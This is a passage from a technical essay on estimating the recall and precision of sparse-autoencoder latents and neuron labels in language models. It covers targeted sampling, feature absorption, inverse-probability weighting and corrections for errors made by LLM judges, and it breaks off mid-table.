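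*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports results from such a test. For autoencoders trained on eight language models, one larger model wrote a label for each latent from passages across its activation range, and another judged whether the latent would fire on new passages. The firing half of the test had up to 50 passages from all four quartiles of activation. The other half had either 50 random non-firing passages or up to 50 on which the latent did not fire but a similar one did.

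For 100 randomly chosen latents per autoencoder, the average AUROC over the eight models fell from 0.79 with random negatives to 0.68 with the harder ones. When the two larger models swapped roles, it fell from 0.76 to 0.68. Guessing gives 0.5, so the harder negatives removed 30% to 40% of the labels' apparent advantage over guessing. These labels often described a general topic well enough to exclude unrelated text, but not to separate a latent from its neighbours.

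The choice of negatives also changed the result of a comparison between autoencoders. The paper is mainly about a single direction that dominates the activations of many language models, and it compares standard autoencoders with ones trained after removing that direction. When Mistral Small wrote the labels for the 100 latents with the largest effect on Qwen-2.5-7B's predictions, removing the direction raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 against random negatives but left it at 0.62 against the harder ones. The pattern was similar for GPT-2. But with the other labeling model, removing the direction improved AUROC against both kinds of negatives, so neither kind is enough to settle the comparison on its own.

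Harder negatives can also reveal misses caused by feature absorption. *SAEBench* describes a latent for words starting with S that might fail to fire on "short" because a latent for that word already carries the information about its first letter. A random negative would seldom contain "short", but passages on which the "short" latent fires would reveal the miss, provided that the search for similar latents found the "short" latent.

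However, none of these scores is a corpus rate. Suppose that a latent for coastal landmarks fires on 20,000 passages where the lighthouse latent doesn't, and that 2,000 of them mention a lighthouse. A sample of 100 of these passages would contain about ten misses, compared with 0.04 in a random sample of 100 from all non-firing passages. Recall would appear to be 80% in a balanced test set that used this sample, and 0.4% if we put the sample's 10% miss rate into the conversion formula as f. Both figures are wrong, the first because firing passages are too common in the test set and the second because the formula applies the 10% rate to all 9,990,000 non-firing passages.

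The score also depends on how close the neighbours are. A wider autoencoder may split one concept among several very similar latents, which makes the negatives harder. It can therefore score lower than a narrower autoencoder even if its labels are just as good.

A uniform sample from the 20,000 passages gives an upper bound on the latent's recall over the whole corpus. If about 10% of the sampled passages mention a lighthouse, the latent misses at least about 2,000 lighthouse passages. With 4,000 hits, its recall is at most about 67%, whatever the remaining 9,970,000 non-firing passages contain.

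## Testing recall on passages chosen for the concept

With random sampling, the judge has to read about 120,000 passages to find enough lighthouses to estimate the lighthouse latent's recall. A concept-targeted sample avoids most of that reading. We choose passages that contain the concept, run the language model on them and count how many make the latent fire.

Recall measured on the collected passages matches recall in the corpus only if those passages resemble the corpus's own concept passages. For example, if the 8,000 lighthouse passages are of three kinds, and the latent detects some kinds much more reliably than others, the measured recall depends on the share of each kind among the collected passages.

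| Kind of passage | In the corpus | Latent fires | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the word "lighthouse", as the main subject | 3,000 | 2,700 | 90% |
| Uses the word "lighthouse" in passing | 3,000 | 1,200 | 40% |
| Mentions a lighthouse without using the word | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| All | 8,000 | 4,000 | 50% |

The third kind includes passages that refer to "the light on the point" or give only the building's name. A sample of the first kind alone would put recall at 90%, and a search for the word "lighthouse" would put it at 65%. In general, if kind j makes up a share sⱼ of the sample and the latent has recall rⱼ on that kind, the sample estimates

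**Σ sⱼrⱼ**

Recall on a targeted sample equals the corpus recall of 50% when the sample has the same shares as the corpus (37.5%, 37.5% and 25%), but its shares usually differ. Researchers have collected concept passages by writing rules, filtering text with a language model, choosing concepts with complete labels or generating new text.

### Rules and word lists

A program can identify some concepts without a judge. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with an autoencoder of 4,096 latents, one of which fired on Arabic script. Unicode, which assigns a number to each character, keeps Arabic characters in their own blocks, so the researchers could calculate how much more likely each token was in Arabic-script text than in the whole dataset. They applied this rule to 40 million tokens and could find Arabic tokens the latent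 missed as easily as those it fired on.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. This precision rose from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for strong ones. The paper's evidence on recall is a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activation and the rule. If the latent were either on or off, that correlation and the 81% precision would imply a recall of about 68%. Its activations vary in strength, so this is only a rough estimate.

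Some of the misses were systematic. In the random examples, the latent did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. When a character took up two tokens, the latent fired only on the second. Counting passages instead of tokens would probably remove most of these misses, because the latent would fire elsewhere in the same passage.

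Errors in a rule also distort the results. The rule for DNA sequences accepted only strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so it rejected sequences that contained spaces or punctuation. The DNA latent fired on some of these, which made it look less precise than it was. The rule for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, also accepted hexadecimal strings. These had a latent of their own, so the base64 latent seemed to miss many examples of its concept. Its correlation with the rule was only 0.38.

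Gao and colleagues derived their rules from the latent's firings. Their program took up to 16 random passages on which a latent fired and cut each one from the front to find the shortest ending that still activated the latent. It then replaced each remaining token in turn with padding and made that position a wildcard if the latent still fired. They measured precision, in the detector convention, as the share of firings in another 16 firing passages that the finished patterns covered. They measured recall as how often the latent fired on text that matched the patterns.

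One latent had 97% recall and 56% precision for its patterns, while another had 6% recall and 5% precision. On average, TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the precision of latents from the classic design and at least 0.9 times the recall.

However, every pattern came from text that activated the latent. A pattern based on "the lighthouse keeper" could reveal a miss when those words appeared in a new context. But if the latent never fired on "the light on the point", no pattern would match such passages, and those misses would not be counted. The 97% is therefore recall for a set of token patterns, and recall for any broader concept could be much lower.

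### Filtering a corpus with a language model

No simple rule can identify every discussion of brain science, so in a July 2024 note, Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find the concepts of the four *Scaling Monosemanticity* latents in ordinary text. For each concept, Claude rated the relevance of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10. For snippets rated at least 9, the researchers counted the latent as firing if it was active on any token. They ran the language model under study on each snippet within a 2,048-token context, because a latent's activation may depend on the surrounding text.

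The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to provide enough snippets. The other three latents failed to fire on most of the snippets about their concepts, even though their strong activations had fitted their labels well. The brain-science latent did not fire on a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, although Claude had rated the passage 10. The latent for tourist attractions did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat.

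If the snippets are a random sample of the corpus and the judge makes no mistakes, filtering is the same as the uniform design from two sections ago, with a language model reading the snippets. In the lighthouse corpus, 160,000 snippets would contain about 128 lighthouse passages, enough to estimate recall to within nine percentage points.

A sample limited to passages rated 9 or 10 estimates recall on passages that are mostly about the concept, which is 90% for the lighthouse latent. A high cutoff would normally inflate recall, so Anthropic's low results are more striking. The best latent for tourist attractions, which responded to descriptions of their history, did fire on every snippet rated 9 or above, but it missed some when the researchers lowered the cutoff.

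The judge's errors matter more for rare concepts. If Claude wrongly accepted one in a thousand of the snippets without a lighthouse, the sample would contain about 160 false examples alongside the 128 real ones, and the lighthouse latent's measured recall would be about 22% instead of 50%. Anthropic found that different versions of Claude mostly agreed with one another and with human spot checks, but the initial comparison used snippets on which the latent fired. The concept is common in those snippets, so false acceptances have less effect.

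Low recall can also mean that the label is too broad. Snippets that the brain-science latent missed often activated other latents, including a latent that responded near the word "brain". The researchers plotted the 50 most responsive latents for each concept and found that different groups of snippets activated different sets of latents. They concluded that one latent's recall does not show how well the whole autoencoder represents a concept. Even the three disappointing latents were among the top 0.1% to 10% of all latents by recall.

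### Complete labels and absorption

A program can label every word by its first letter, so it can find every hit and miss for that concept. *A is for Absorption* tested first-letter recall on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders. The prompts gave a few examples, such as that "tartan" starts with T, and ended by asking for the first letter of a new word. The researchers recorded the model's activation vector at that word and trained a linear probe to identify the first letter from it. For each letter, they then chose the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction for that letter.

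The latent chosen for words starting with S had an F1 of 81%, but it did not activate on "short", the example from the previous section, even though the probe detected the S in the same activation vector. A latent for "short" activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the S latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstructed vector. Setting the "short" latent to zero damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than setting any other latent to zero. Most of this damage disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the latent's direction that it shared with the probe.

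This is absorption, which the paper traces to training that favours few active latents. Every "short" starts with S, so an autoencoder with separate latents for the two concepts would have to activate both. It can activate just one if the "short" latent also includes the S direction. Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and training penalises the sum of the activations. Two latents with an activation of 1 each give a sum of 2, while a single latent that points halfway between them can produce the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.

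A small simulation produced the same effect. The data had four concepts, including a general one present in 25% of inputs and a specific one present in 5%, always together with the general one. The autoencoder learned a latent for the general concept that fired only when the specific one was absent. Its precision was 100%, but its recall was 80% because it missed 5 of every 25 cases. When all four concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered each one perfectly.

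Absorption makes misses systematic. If a latent for words starting with S always fails on "short" and a few other words, it will appear to have perfect recall on a list without those words. Any long list of S words would reveal the problem if the latent instead missed a random 20% of them. Similarly, an autoencoder might have a latent for Virginia Woolf's novel *To the Lighthouse* and a lighthouse latent that never fires when the novel comes up. Testing the lighthouse latent on a thousand passages about coastal towers would not reveal those misses.

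The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. A token counts as absorbed if none of the letter's main latents fire on it and one other latent, which points partly in the probe's direction, has a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other. This definition excludes misses with several absorbing latents and cases where the main latent fires only weakly, so the researchers expect the rate to underestimate absorption. The rate was higher in autoencoders with more latents and in those that let fewer fire at a time.

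The first-letter task has since become a standard test. *SAEBench* extended it to cover partial absorption and absorption by several latents, and removed a restriction to earlier layers. Matryoshka autoencoders had the least absorption of the seven designs *SAEBench* compared. They train nested groups of latents so that the smaller groups must also reconstruct the input on their own. *Tree SAE* (2026) follows the original procedure and treats a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 40%.

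Low recall and absorption are different things. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, studied 36 autoencoders on 168,964 tokens. For each letter, they chose the latent that fired least often among those with a recall of at least 70% on the letter's tokens. In one autoencoder, the S latent missed 682 tokens, and a latent for "st" fired on 306 of them. Across the autoencoders, the absorption rate correlated at 0.95 with the share of tokens that the main latent missed and another latent took over, but at only 0.15 with the share of all tokens that the main latent missed.

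In the same paper, absorption often involved two overlapping concepts rather than a specific one inside a general one. About half of the tokens that activated absorbing latents did not start with the letter in question. For example, the "st" latent also fired on "estanding". The letter latents did not match their labels exactly either. The one for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to respond to a B near the start of a token. A rule describing this latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the whole vocabulary was 0.55.

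These figures also weight every vocabulary token equally. "Short" counts as much as a rare word starting with S, although a latent that misses "short" will make far more errors in ordinary text than one that misses the rare word.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) extend the test from letters to families of related concepts. Their autoencoder replaces single latents with groups that can represent several directions at once. On GPT-2, it had less absorption than a standard autoencoder but reconstructed the activations less accurately. In Mistral-7B, they selected 77 standard latents that responded to month names, compared with eight of their groups. If each standard latent responds to only some months or contexts, none will have high recall for "months", even if together they cover every mention.

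### Text written from the label

Most concepts have no complete list of examples, but a language model can write some. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each neuron's label and put each one in a sentence. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of its examples, which is the recall reported earlier. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one for colours fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

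The 64% applies to neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 on the simulation test, so labels with lower scores might do worse. Each example also counts equally toward the 64%, however rare it is in the corpus. Suppose a neuron is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001" but fires only on "2000". A list with one example of each gives a recall of 50%. If "2000" were nine times as common as "2001" in the corpus, recall there would be 90%. So testing on generated examples can underestimate recall in the corpus when they include too many rare cases.

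The "clarity" score in *FADE* also uses text that a language model writes from the label. It measures how well the latent's activation separates this text from random corpus passages, and equals 2 × AUROC − 1. For a latent that is either on or off, with ties counting as half, clarity equals recall on the generated texts minus the firing rate on the random passages. The lighthouse latent fires on 0.1% of random passages, so its clarity would be very close to its recall on the generated texts.

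Clarity was low for many latents in Gemma Scope, and lower in the larger of two autoencoders:

| Labels | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Written for *FADE* | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| From Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Changing the labels affected the scores at least as much as changing the autoencoder, so the scores don't measure the latents alone. In one example, a unit was labelled "belt" but responded to the idiom "under one's belt". If a model wrote text about leather belts, the unit would not activate on it. The paper suggests that larger autoencoders divide concepts more finely, which makes an exact label harder to write.

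### Text written from the latent's own examples

Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the label. For each latent, they collect 15 snippets on which it fires: the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled in proportion to activation. GPT-4.1-mini reads the snippets, with the firing tokens marked, and writes ten new texts that share what the snippets have in common and vary in the same ways. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which the latent fires. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the latent less likely to fire on the resulting texts, apparently because some labels were too general.

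The main experiment used a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million latents. Of 10,000 latents drawn at random, 2,061 met the two conditions from the first section, having enough firing examples and still firing on their shortened snippets. Most of these had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 that also scored at least 0.9 on the label test from *SAEBench*, 82 had a sensitivity of 50% or less, including 23 at 20% or less. Scores on the label test had a correlation of only 0.24 with sensitivity.

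The 82 latents are 6% of those that passed all three conditions, and with only ten texts per latent, some may be included by chance. The 6% does not cover the 7,939 latents that fired too rarely or needed more context than a snippet provides. The lighthouse latent would fire on about 62 passages of 32 tokens in a sample of 2 million tokens, which is more than the 15 required, but a latent that fired a fifth as often would not qualify.

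A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written bad examples. To check, annotators compared 102 texts with real snippets for the same latent, without knowing where each text came from. All the latents had scored at least 0.9 on the label test.

| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real text on which the latent fired | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated text on which the latent did not fire | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" |
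| Text generated for a different latent | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

Annotators called only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated. Bad examples therefore explain few of the misses, at least by human standards of similarity. (One of the researchers was among the annotators.)

Generated text can still differ from the corpus in ways that annotators overlook, and the resulting misses make measured recall too low. In about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word that was supposed to activate the latent, and the latent failed more often in these texts. Eight latents with good label scores had a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, the paper's suspected cause is that texts started with the target word.

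Starting from the latent's own examples has the opposite effect. The new texts resemble passages on which the latent fires, so they over-represent the kinds that it detects well. If they match the firing passages in kind and are otherwise typical of the corpus, the expected result is

**Σ sⱼrⱼ² ÷ Σ sⱼrⱼ**

where sⱼ is now kind j's share of the concept passages in the corpus. This is never lower than true recall. For the lighthouse latent, it is 73% instead of 50%, because only 2.5% of its firing passages mention a lighthouse without using the word, compared with 25% of all lighthouse passages. (This leaves out its false firings, which a real set of examples would include.) Using mostly the strongest examples would push the result towards 90%.

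High sensitivity is therefore weak evidence of high recall in the corpus, but low sensitivity is more informative because it means the latent misses texts that closely resemble its best examples.

Sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew. In Gemma Scope, the average was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for differences in how often the latents fired. These averages include only the latents that passed the first two conditions, about 49% of those tested in the smaller autoencoders and 21% in the largest. If the excluded latents were also less sensitive, the true decline would be steeper.

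Absorption is a plausible cause of the lower sensitivity in larger autoencoders, since it also increases with the number of latents and both problems lessen when more latents can fire at once. But sensitivity fell with size in all seven designs from *SAEBench*, including the Matryoshka autoencoders that had the least absorption. Either absorption of first letters poorly predicts absorption of other concepts, or something else also makes latents in larger autoencoders less reliable.

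### Why these samples don't give precision

In a sample of 100 lighthouse passages, the latent would fire on about 50, and every firing would be correct. Precision would appear to be 100% because the sample excludes the 6,000 non-lighthouse passages on which the latent also fires.

Adding 100 random passages without lighthouses would barely help. The latent fires on 0.06% of such passages, so we would expect 0.06 false firings and an apparent precision of 99.9%. The corpus has 1,249 passages without a lighthouse for every one with a lighthouse, so we would need to add 124,900 passages to match that ratio. These would produce about 75 false firings and the correct precision of 40%. Reweighting a smaller sample to match the corpus would correct the proportions, but the estimate would be very unstable because it would depend on so few false firings.

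Choosing harder passages, such as ones about harbours and foghorns, would produce more false firings, but the measured rate would not be the rate in the corpus. The same is true of harder negatives in balanced test sets.

Bricken and colleagues could calculate precision for Arabic script because their rule covered all the text in the dataset. Huang and colleagues drew a second sample to estimate precision. They searched a large corpus for text on which each neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fitted the label. Their average F1 of 0.56 therefore combines recall on sentences that a language model wrote with precision on corpus text.

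## Correcting for unequal sampling and labelling errors

A search that concentrates on passages likely to be about lighthouses finds more misses per judgement than a random search, but it makes some passages much more likely to be selected than others. If we know each passage's chance of selection, we can correct for this by weighting. The judge's mistakes are harder to correct, and for a rare concept they can distort the estimates more than the unequal sampling does.

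### Weighting by the chance of selection

Let πᵢ be the probability that passage i enters the sample, and let cᵢ be 1 if the passage contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated number of concept passages in the corpus is a sum over the sampled passages:

**Σ cᵢ ÷ πᵢ**

A passage with one chance in 20 of selection counts as 20 passages. Over many samples it turns up one time in 20, so it contributes exactly 1 on average, as it would in a full count. This is inverse-probability weighting. If fᵢ is 1 when the latent fires on passage i and 0 otherwise, one weighted sample gives both of the numbers we want:

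**recall = Σ (fᵢcᵢ ÷ πᵢ) ÷ Σ (cᵢ ÷ πᵢ)**

**precision = Σ (fᵢcᵢ ÷ πᵢ) ÷ Σ (fᵢ ÷ πᵢ)**

Sampling from activation bands is a special case in which every passage in a band has the same πᵢ. The sample of 500 firing and 5,000 non-firing passages is another example, where each hit represented 20 passages and each miss represented 1,998.

Importance sampling is a similar method. It makes n independent draws, each of which picks passage i with probability qᵢ, and estimates the total as the average of cᵢ ÷ qᵢ over the draws. The same passage can be drawn twice, which wastes a judgement. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) instead proposes Poisson sampling, which includes each item independently with its own probability. Poisson sampling outperformed importance sampling in theory and in experiments on classifiers.

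The ideal qᵢ would be proportional to cᵢ. Every draw would then be one of the 8,000 lighthouse passages, each with probability 1 in 8,000, and a single draw would give the exact total. But this requires already knowing which passages mention a lighthouse, so we have to estimate this with a model that takes little compute. If the model gives passage i a well-calibrated probability gᵢ of containing the concept, the best qᵢ is proportional to √gᵢ. If a passage has a 1% chance of mentioning a lighthouse, we should therefore draw it a tenth as often as one that certainly does, rather than a hundredth.

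Every passage needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't account for passages that could never be selected. If we found misses only by searching for the word "lighthouse", we would never find the 1,900 misses that don't use the word. The recall estimate would approach about 66% however many results we judged, and we couldn't detect the error from the sample. Weighting also can't correct estimates from a test set of generated text, because no corpus passage has any chance of being included.

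A tiny chance of selection is enough in principle, but it makes the estimate erratic. A miss with a one-in-a-million chance of selection would count as a million misses if it were drawn. The usual safeguard is to draw a fixed share γ of the sample uniformly from the whole corpus. No passage can then count for more than 1 ÷ γ times what it would in a uniform sample of the same size.

### A cheap model that picks the examples

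*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2026) tested labels for neurons in two image classifiers. It used importance sampling to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept over 50,000 images. Paying crowd workers to judge every image would cost about $600 for one neuron and one label.

SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, estimated how likely each image was to show the concept. The researchers sampled images in proportion to the product of this estimate and the neuron's activation, each standardised to have an average of zero. They made 20% of the draws uniformly and weighted every image to correct for its chance of selection. This matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about a thirteenth of the images. A better way of pooling the workers' answers reduced the number of ratings by a further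 factor of three, for a total reduction of about 40-fold. A 2025 preprint had reported the two reductions as about 30-fold and fivefold. The full study covered 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels and cost $2,160.

The saving depends on the cheap model. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* groups neurons by how well SigLIP could detect their concepts, and gives the average relative error in the correlation after 180 images:

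| SigLIP's AUROC for the concept | Neurons | Error, uniform sample | Error, guided sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

The guided sample was no worse than a uniform one when SigLIP performed close to chance, and its error was more than seven times smaller when SigLIP was nearly perfect.

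The experiments estimated a correlation for neurons in vision models, so we are inferring that the method would help estimate the recall of latents in a language model. A text version would need a text model that takes little compute to run, perhaps one that compares an embedding of each passage with an embedding of the label. One pass over the corpus would produce passage embeddings that could be reused for every label.

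To estimate recall, we would also have to change the sampling rule. The lighthouse latent's average activation is very close to zero, so a non-firing passage is close to average and gets a low sampling probability. If we treat the latent as on or off, the ideal rule for correlation picks a hit about 1,000 times as often as a miss. That suits correlation, which depends mostly on the hits, but recall also depends on the misses. We should therefore sample the non-firing passages according to the cheap model's predictions alone.

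### Searching the non-firing passages

Suppose a classifier that takes little compute reads all 9,990,000 passages on which the lighthouse latent does not fire. It flags 20,000 of them, including 3,600 of the 4,000 misses. We can't estimate the number of misses by counting the flags, because most of the flags are wrong. *Scalable Model-Assisted Multi-Target Estimation in Large Image Collections* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in scientific image analysis, where a model's prediction errors bias any total computed from its output. Having people label a sample of the images can remove the bias.

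If the judge reads 300 flagged passages and 1,000 unflagged ones, about 54 of the flagged passages (18%) will mention a lighthouse, which implies 3,600 misses among all 20,000 flagged passages. The 9,970,000 unflagged passages contain only 400 misses, so the sample of 1,000 will include none of them 96% of the time. In that case, the estimated recall is 4,000 ÷ 7,600, or about 53%.

That is close to the true 50%. The same effort without the classifier would do much worse, because a random sample of 1,300 non-firing passages would contain no misses 59% of the time, giving an estimated recall of 100%.

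However, recall could be as low as about 11%. By the rule of three, finding no misses in a sample of 1,000 unflagged passages is compatible with about 30,000 misses among all unflagged passages. A random sample of 1,300 passages with no misses would have put the lower limit at about 15%, so using the classifier has not raised that limit. If the judge finds one lighthouse in the unflagged sample, it represents 9,970 misses, and the recall estimate drops to about 23%.

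Targeting reduces the problem, but the unflagged passages may still contain misses. We know that the classifier flags 90% of the misses only because the example is invented. If the unflagged passages contained 30,000 misses, it would flag only 11%, and the judge's sample would usually look much the same. To estimate the latent's recall, we now need to know the classifier's recall.

The best allocation, using the formula given earlier for activation bands, would assign 89% of the judgements of non-firing passages to the unflagged ones, even though they contain only a tenth of the misses. With that split, about 7,500 judgements estimate the number of misses as precisely as 60,000 judgements of non-firing passages drawn at random. If the classifier caught 99% of the misses while flagging the same number of passages, about 1,200 judgements would be enough.

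Wei and colleagues tested this kind of design on the toxic comments that their keyword filter had missed, which made up 4.1% of the comments still visible. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to score comments for toxicity, divided the comments into bins by score and sampled from each bin. The best versions needed about half as many labels as random sampling to estimate the share of toxic comments to within 20%, while the worst did no better. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because a person decides whether each sampled comment is toxic.

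They recommend bins with equal numbers of comments and, like Kumar and Raj, a small first sample from each. They add one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless one to each sample so that no bin appears free of toxic comments. Equal-sized bins are less suitable for a concept as rare as lighthouses. If we split the non-firing passages into ten equal bins, the top one would hold 999,000 passages, and even if it contained every miss, only 0.4% of its passages would mention a lighthouse. The top bin needs to be much smaller, like the 20,000 flagged passages.

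*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) deals with even rarer cases, such as finding matching records in two databases, where there may be a million non-matches for every match. Its method starts from a model's guesses and revises the sampling probabilities as labels arrive. For a fixed number of labels, its average error was lower than that of earlier methods. A researcher who uses this method on latents has to record each passage's selection probability when it is drawn, because the weights depend on it.

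### What the judge's mistakes do

All of these calculations assume a perfect judge. Suppose instead that the judge recognises every lighthouse but also sees one in 1% of the passages without any. If it read the whole corpus, it would report these totals:

| | Real lighthouses | False ones | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 4,000 | 60 | 4,060 |
| Latent does not fire | 4,000 | 99,860 | 103,860 |

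Precision would appear to be 40.6%, which is almost correct, but recall would appear to be 4,060 ÷ 107,920, or about 4% instead of 50%. The judge labels 99% of passages correctly, but nearly all the passages are non-firing ones without a lighthouse, so its mistakes on those outnumber the real misses by 25 to one.

The opposite mistake is much less harmful. A judge that overlooks 10% of lighthouses but never labels anything else as one would give a precision estimate of 36%. The recall estimate would stay at 50% as long as the judge overlooked the same share of hits and misses.

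Unequal sampling gives some labelling errors more weight than others. In the sample of 300 flagged and 1,000 unflagged passages, each flagged passage represents 67 passages and each unflagged one represents 9,970, so an error on an unflagged passage counts about 150 times as much. The judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly accept about ten of the unflagged passages, which would add nearly 100,000 false misses to the estimate.

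Human judges can be much less accurate than this. *Beyond Top Activations* estimated that its crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. In the main study, their agreement was 0.19 for one image model and 0.27 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 on a smaller set of images. Careless workers probably account for some of the difference, but some labels were also ambiguous or meaningless, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which one labelling method sometimes produced.

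The researchers pooled several answers about an image using Bayes' rule, starting from a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5% and an error rate of 23%, one "yes" raises the probability to 15%, and three out of three "yes" answers raise it to 66%, whereas a majority vote would treat those three answers as certain.

Prior probabilities are far lower for misses. Only 0.04% of the lighthouse latent's non-firing passages mention a lighthouse. If three such workers all reported a lighthouse in a random non-firing passage, they would be right 1.5% of the time. To reach 95%, nine workers would all have to report one, and their mistakes would have to be independent, which is unlikely when a passage is confusing.

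The choice of prior can also change the scores. Replacing the fixed 5% prior with SigLIP's estimate for each image raised the best labelling method's average correlation from 0.10 to 0.25 for the vision transformer, one of the two classifiers. That method also used SigLIP to choose its labels, so the prior may have favoured it. With the fixed prior, its lead over the runner-up was small enough to be due to chance.

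### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If we know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, we can work backwards from its answers. Let θ be the true share of passages with the concept, s the share of concept passages that the judge accepts, and e the share of other passages that it wrongly accepts. The judge will accept a share p of all the passages, where

**p = sθ + e(1 − θ), so θ = (p − e) ÷ (s − e)**

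Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend using it for the same purpose and estimating s and e from a calibration set that people have also labelled.

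They point out that the uncorrected share is too high when θ is below e ÷ (e + 1 − s) and too low when it is above. For a judge that overlooks 10% of lighthouses and wrongly accepts 1% of other passages, the threshold is about 9%. Its uncorrected labels would therefore understate the lighthouse latent's 40% precision and greatly overstate the 0.04% share of misses among non-firing passages.

The correction works well for precision. For the judge that finds every lighthouse and has a false-positive rate of 1%, assuming a rate of 0.9% or 1.1% instead changes the corrected precision by less than a tenth of a point. The same small errors ruin the estimate of recall:

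| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected number of misses | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90% | 14,077 | 22% |
| 0.98% | 6,017 | 40% |
| 1.00% (correct) | 4,000 | 50% |
| 1.02% | 1,982 | 67% |
| 1.10% | −6,097 | impossible |

People would have to label about 950,000 passages without lighthouses to estimate the rate to within 0.02 percentage points. If they instead labelled 60,000 random non-firing passages, they could estimate recall directly, without the judge.

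Having the judge read more passages does not help either, as the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use makes clear:

**Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² e(1 − e) ÷ m₀ + θ² s(1 − s) ÷ m₁] ÷ (s − e)²**

Here n is the number of passages that only the judge has labelled, and the calibration set has m₀ passages without the concept and m₁ with it. When θ is tiny, the last term in the brackets is close to zero. A larger n shrinks the first term, but the middle term stays at about e(1 − e) ÷ m₀. With 1,000 calibration passages without a lighthouse, the standard error is at least 0.32 percentage points, eight times the 0.04% we are trying to estimate.

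Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten calibration examples of each kind first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to label. In one of their examples, about 200 labels were enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. An interval of about that width would be useful for precision, but it is too wide for estimating the share of non-firing passages that mention a lighthouse, which is only 0.04%.

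The correction can also produce a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. In a calibration set, the model labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so its false-positive rate was 3.2%. When the model labelled less than 3.2% of a group of pairs as similar, the corrected share of similar pairs would have been negative, so the paper set it to zero.

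This is harmless if the question is whether something is common. But if a judge with those error rates read 1,000 random non-firing passages, it would accept fewer than 3.2% of them nearly half the time. In those cases, the corrected number of misses would be zero, and the lighthouse latent would appear to have perfect recall. Three mistakes in 94 are also compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%. The paper's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty by redrawing the model's error rates along with the sample of papers.

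### Error rates measured on other passages

The correction assumes that the judge is as accurate on the corpus as on the calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the concept is much more common in one than the other, as long as s and e stay the same. This helps because any practical calibration set would contain far more lighthouses than a random sample.

But e may well differ between firing and non-firing passages. Many of the lighthouse latent's false firings might be on passages about harbours and foghorns, where a judge could easily imagine a lighthouse. Most non-firing passages have nothing to do with the sea. A false-positive rate measured on firing passages would therefore be too high for non-firing ones, and using it could make the corrected number of misses negative. Each group needs its own calibration set.

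*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much a judge's accuracy can vary. Two language models graded two smaller models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler summarises a judge's accuracy as J, which is s − e in the notation used here. A J of 1 is perfect, and a J of 0 is no better than guessing.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
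|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
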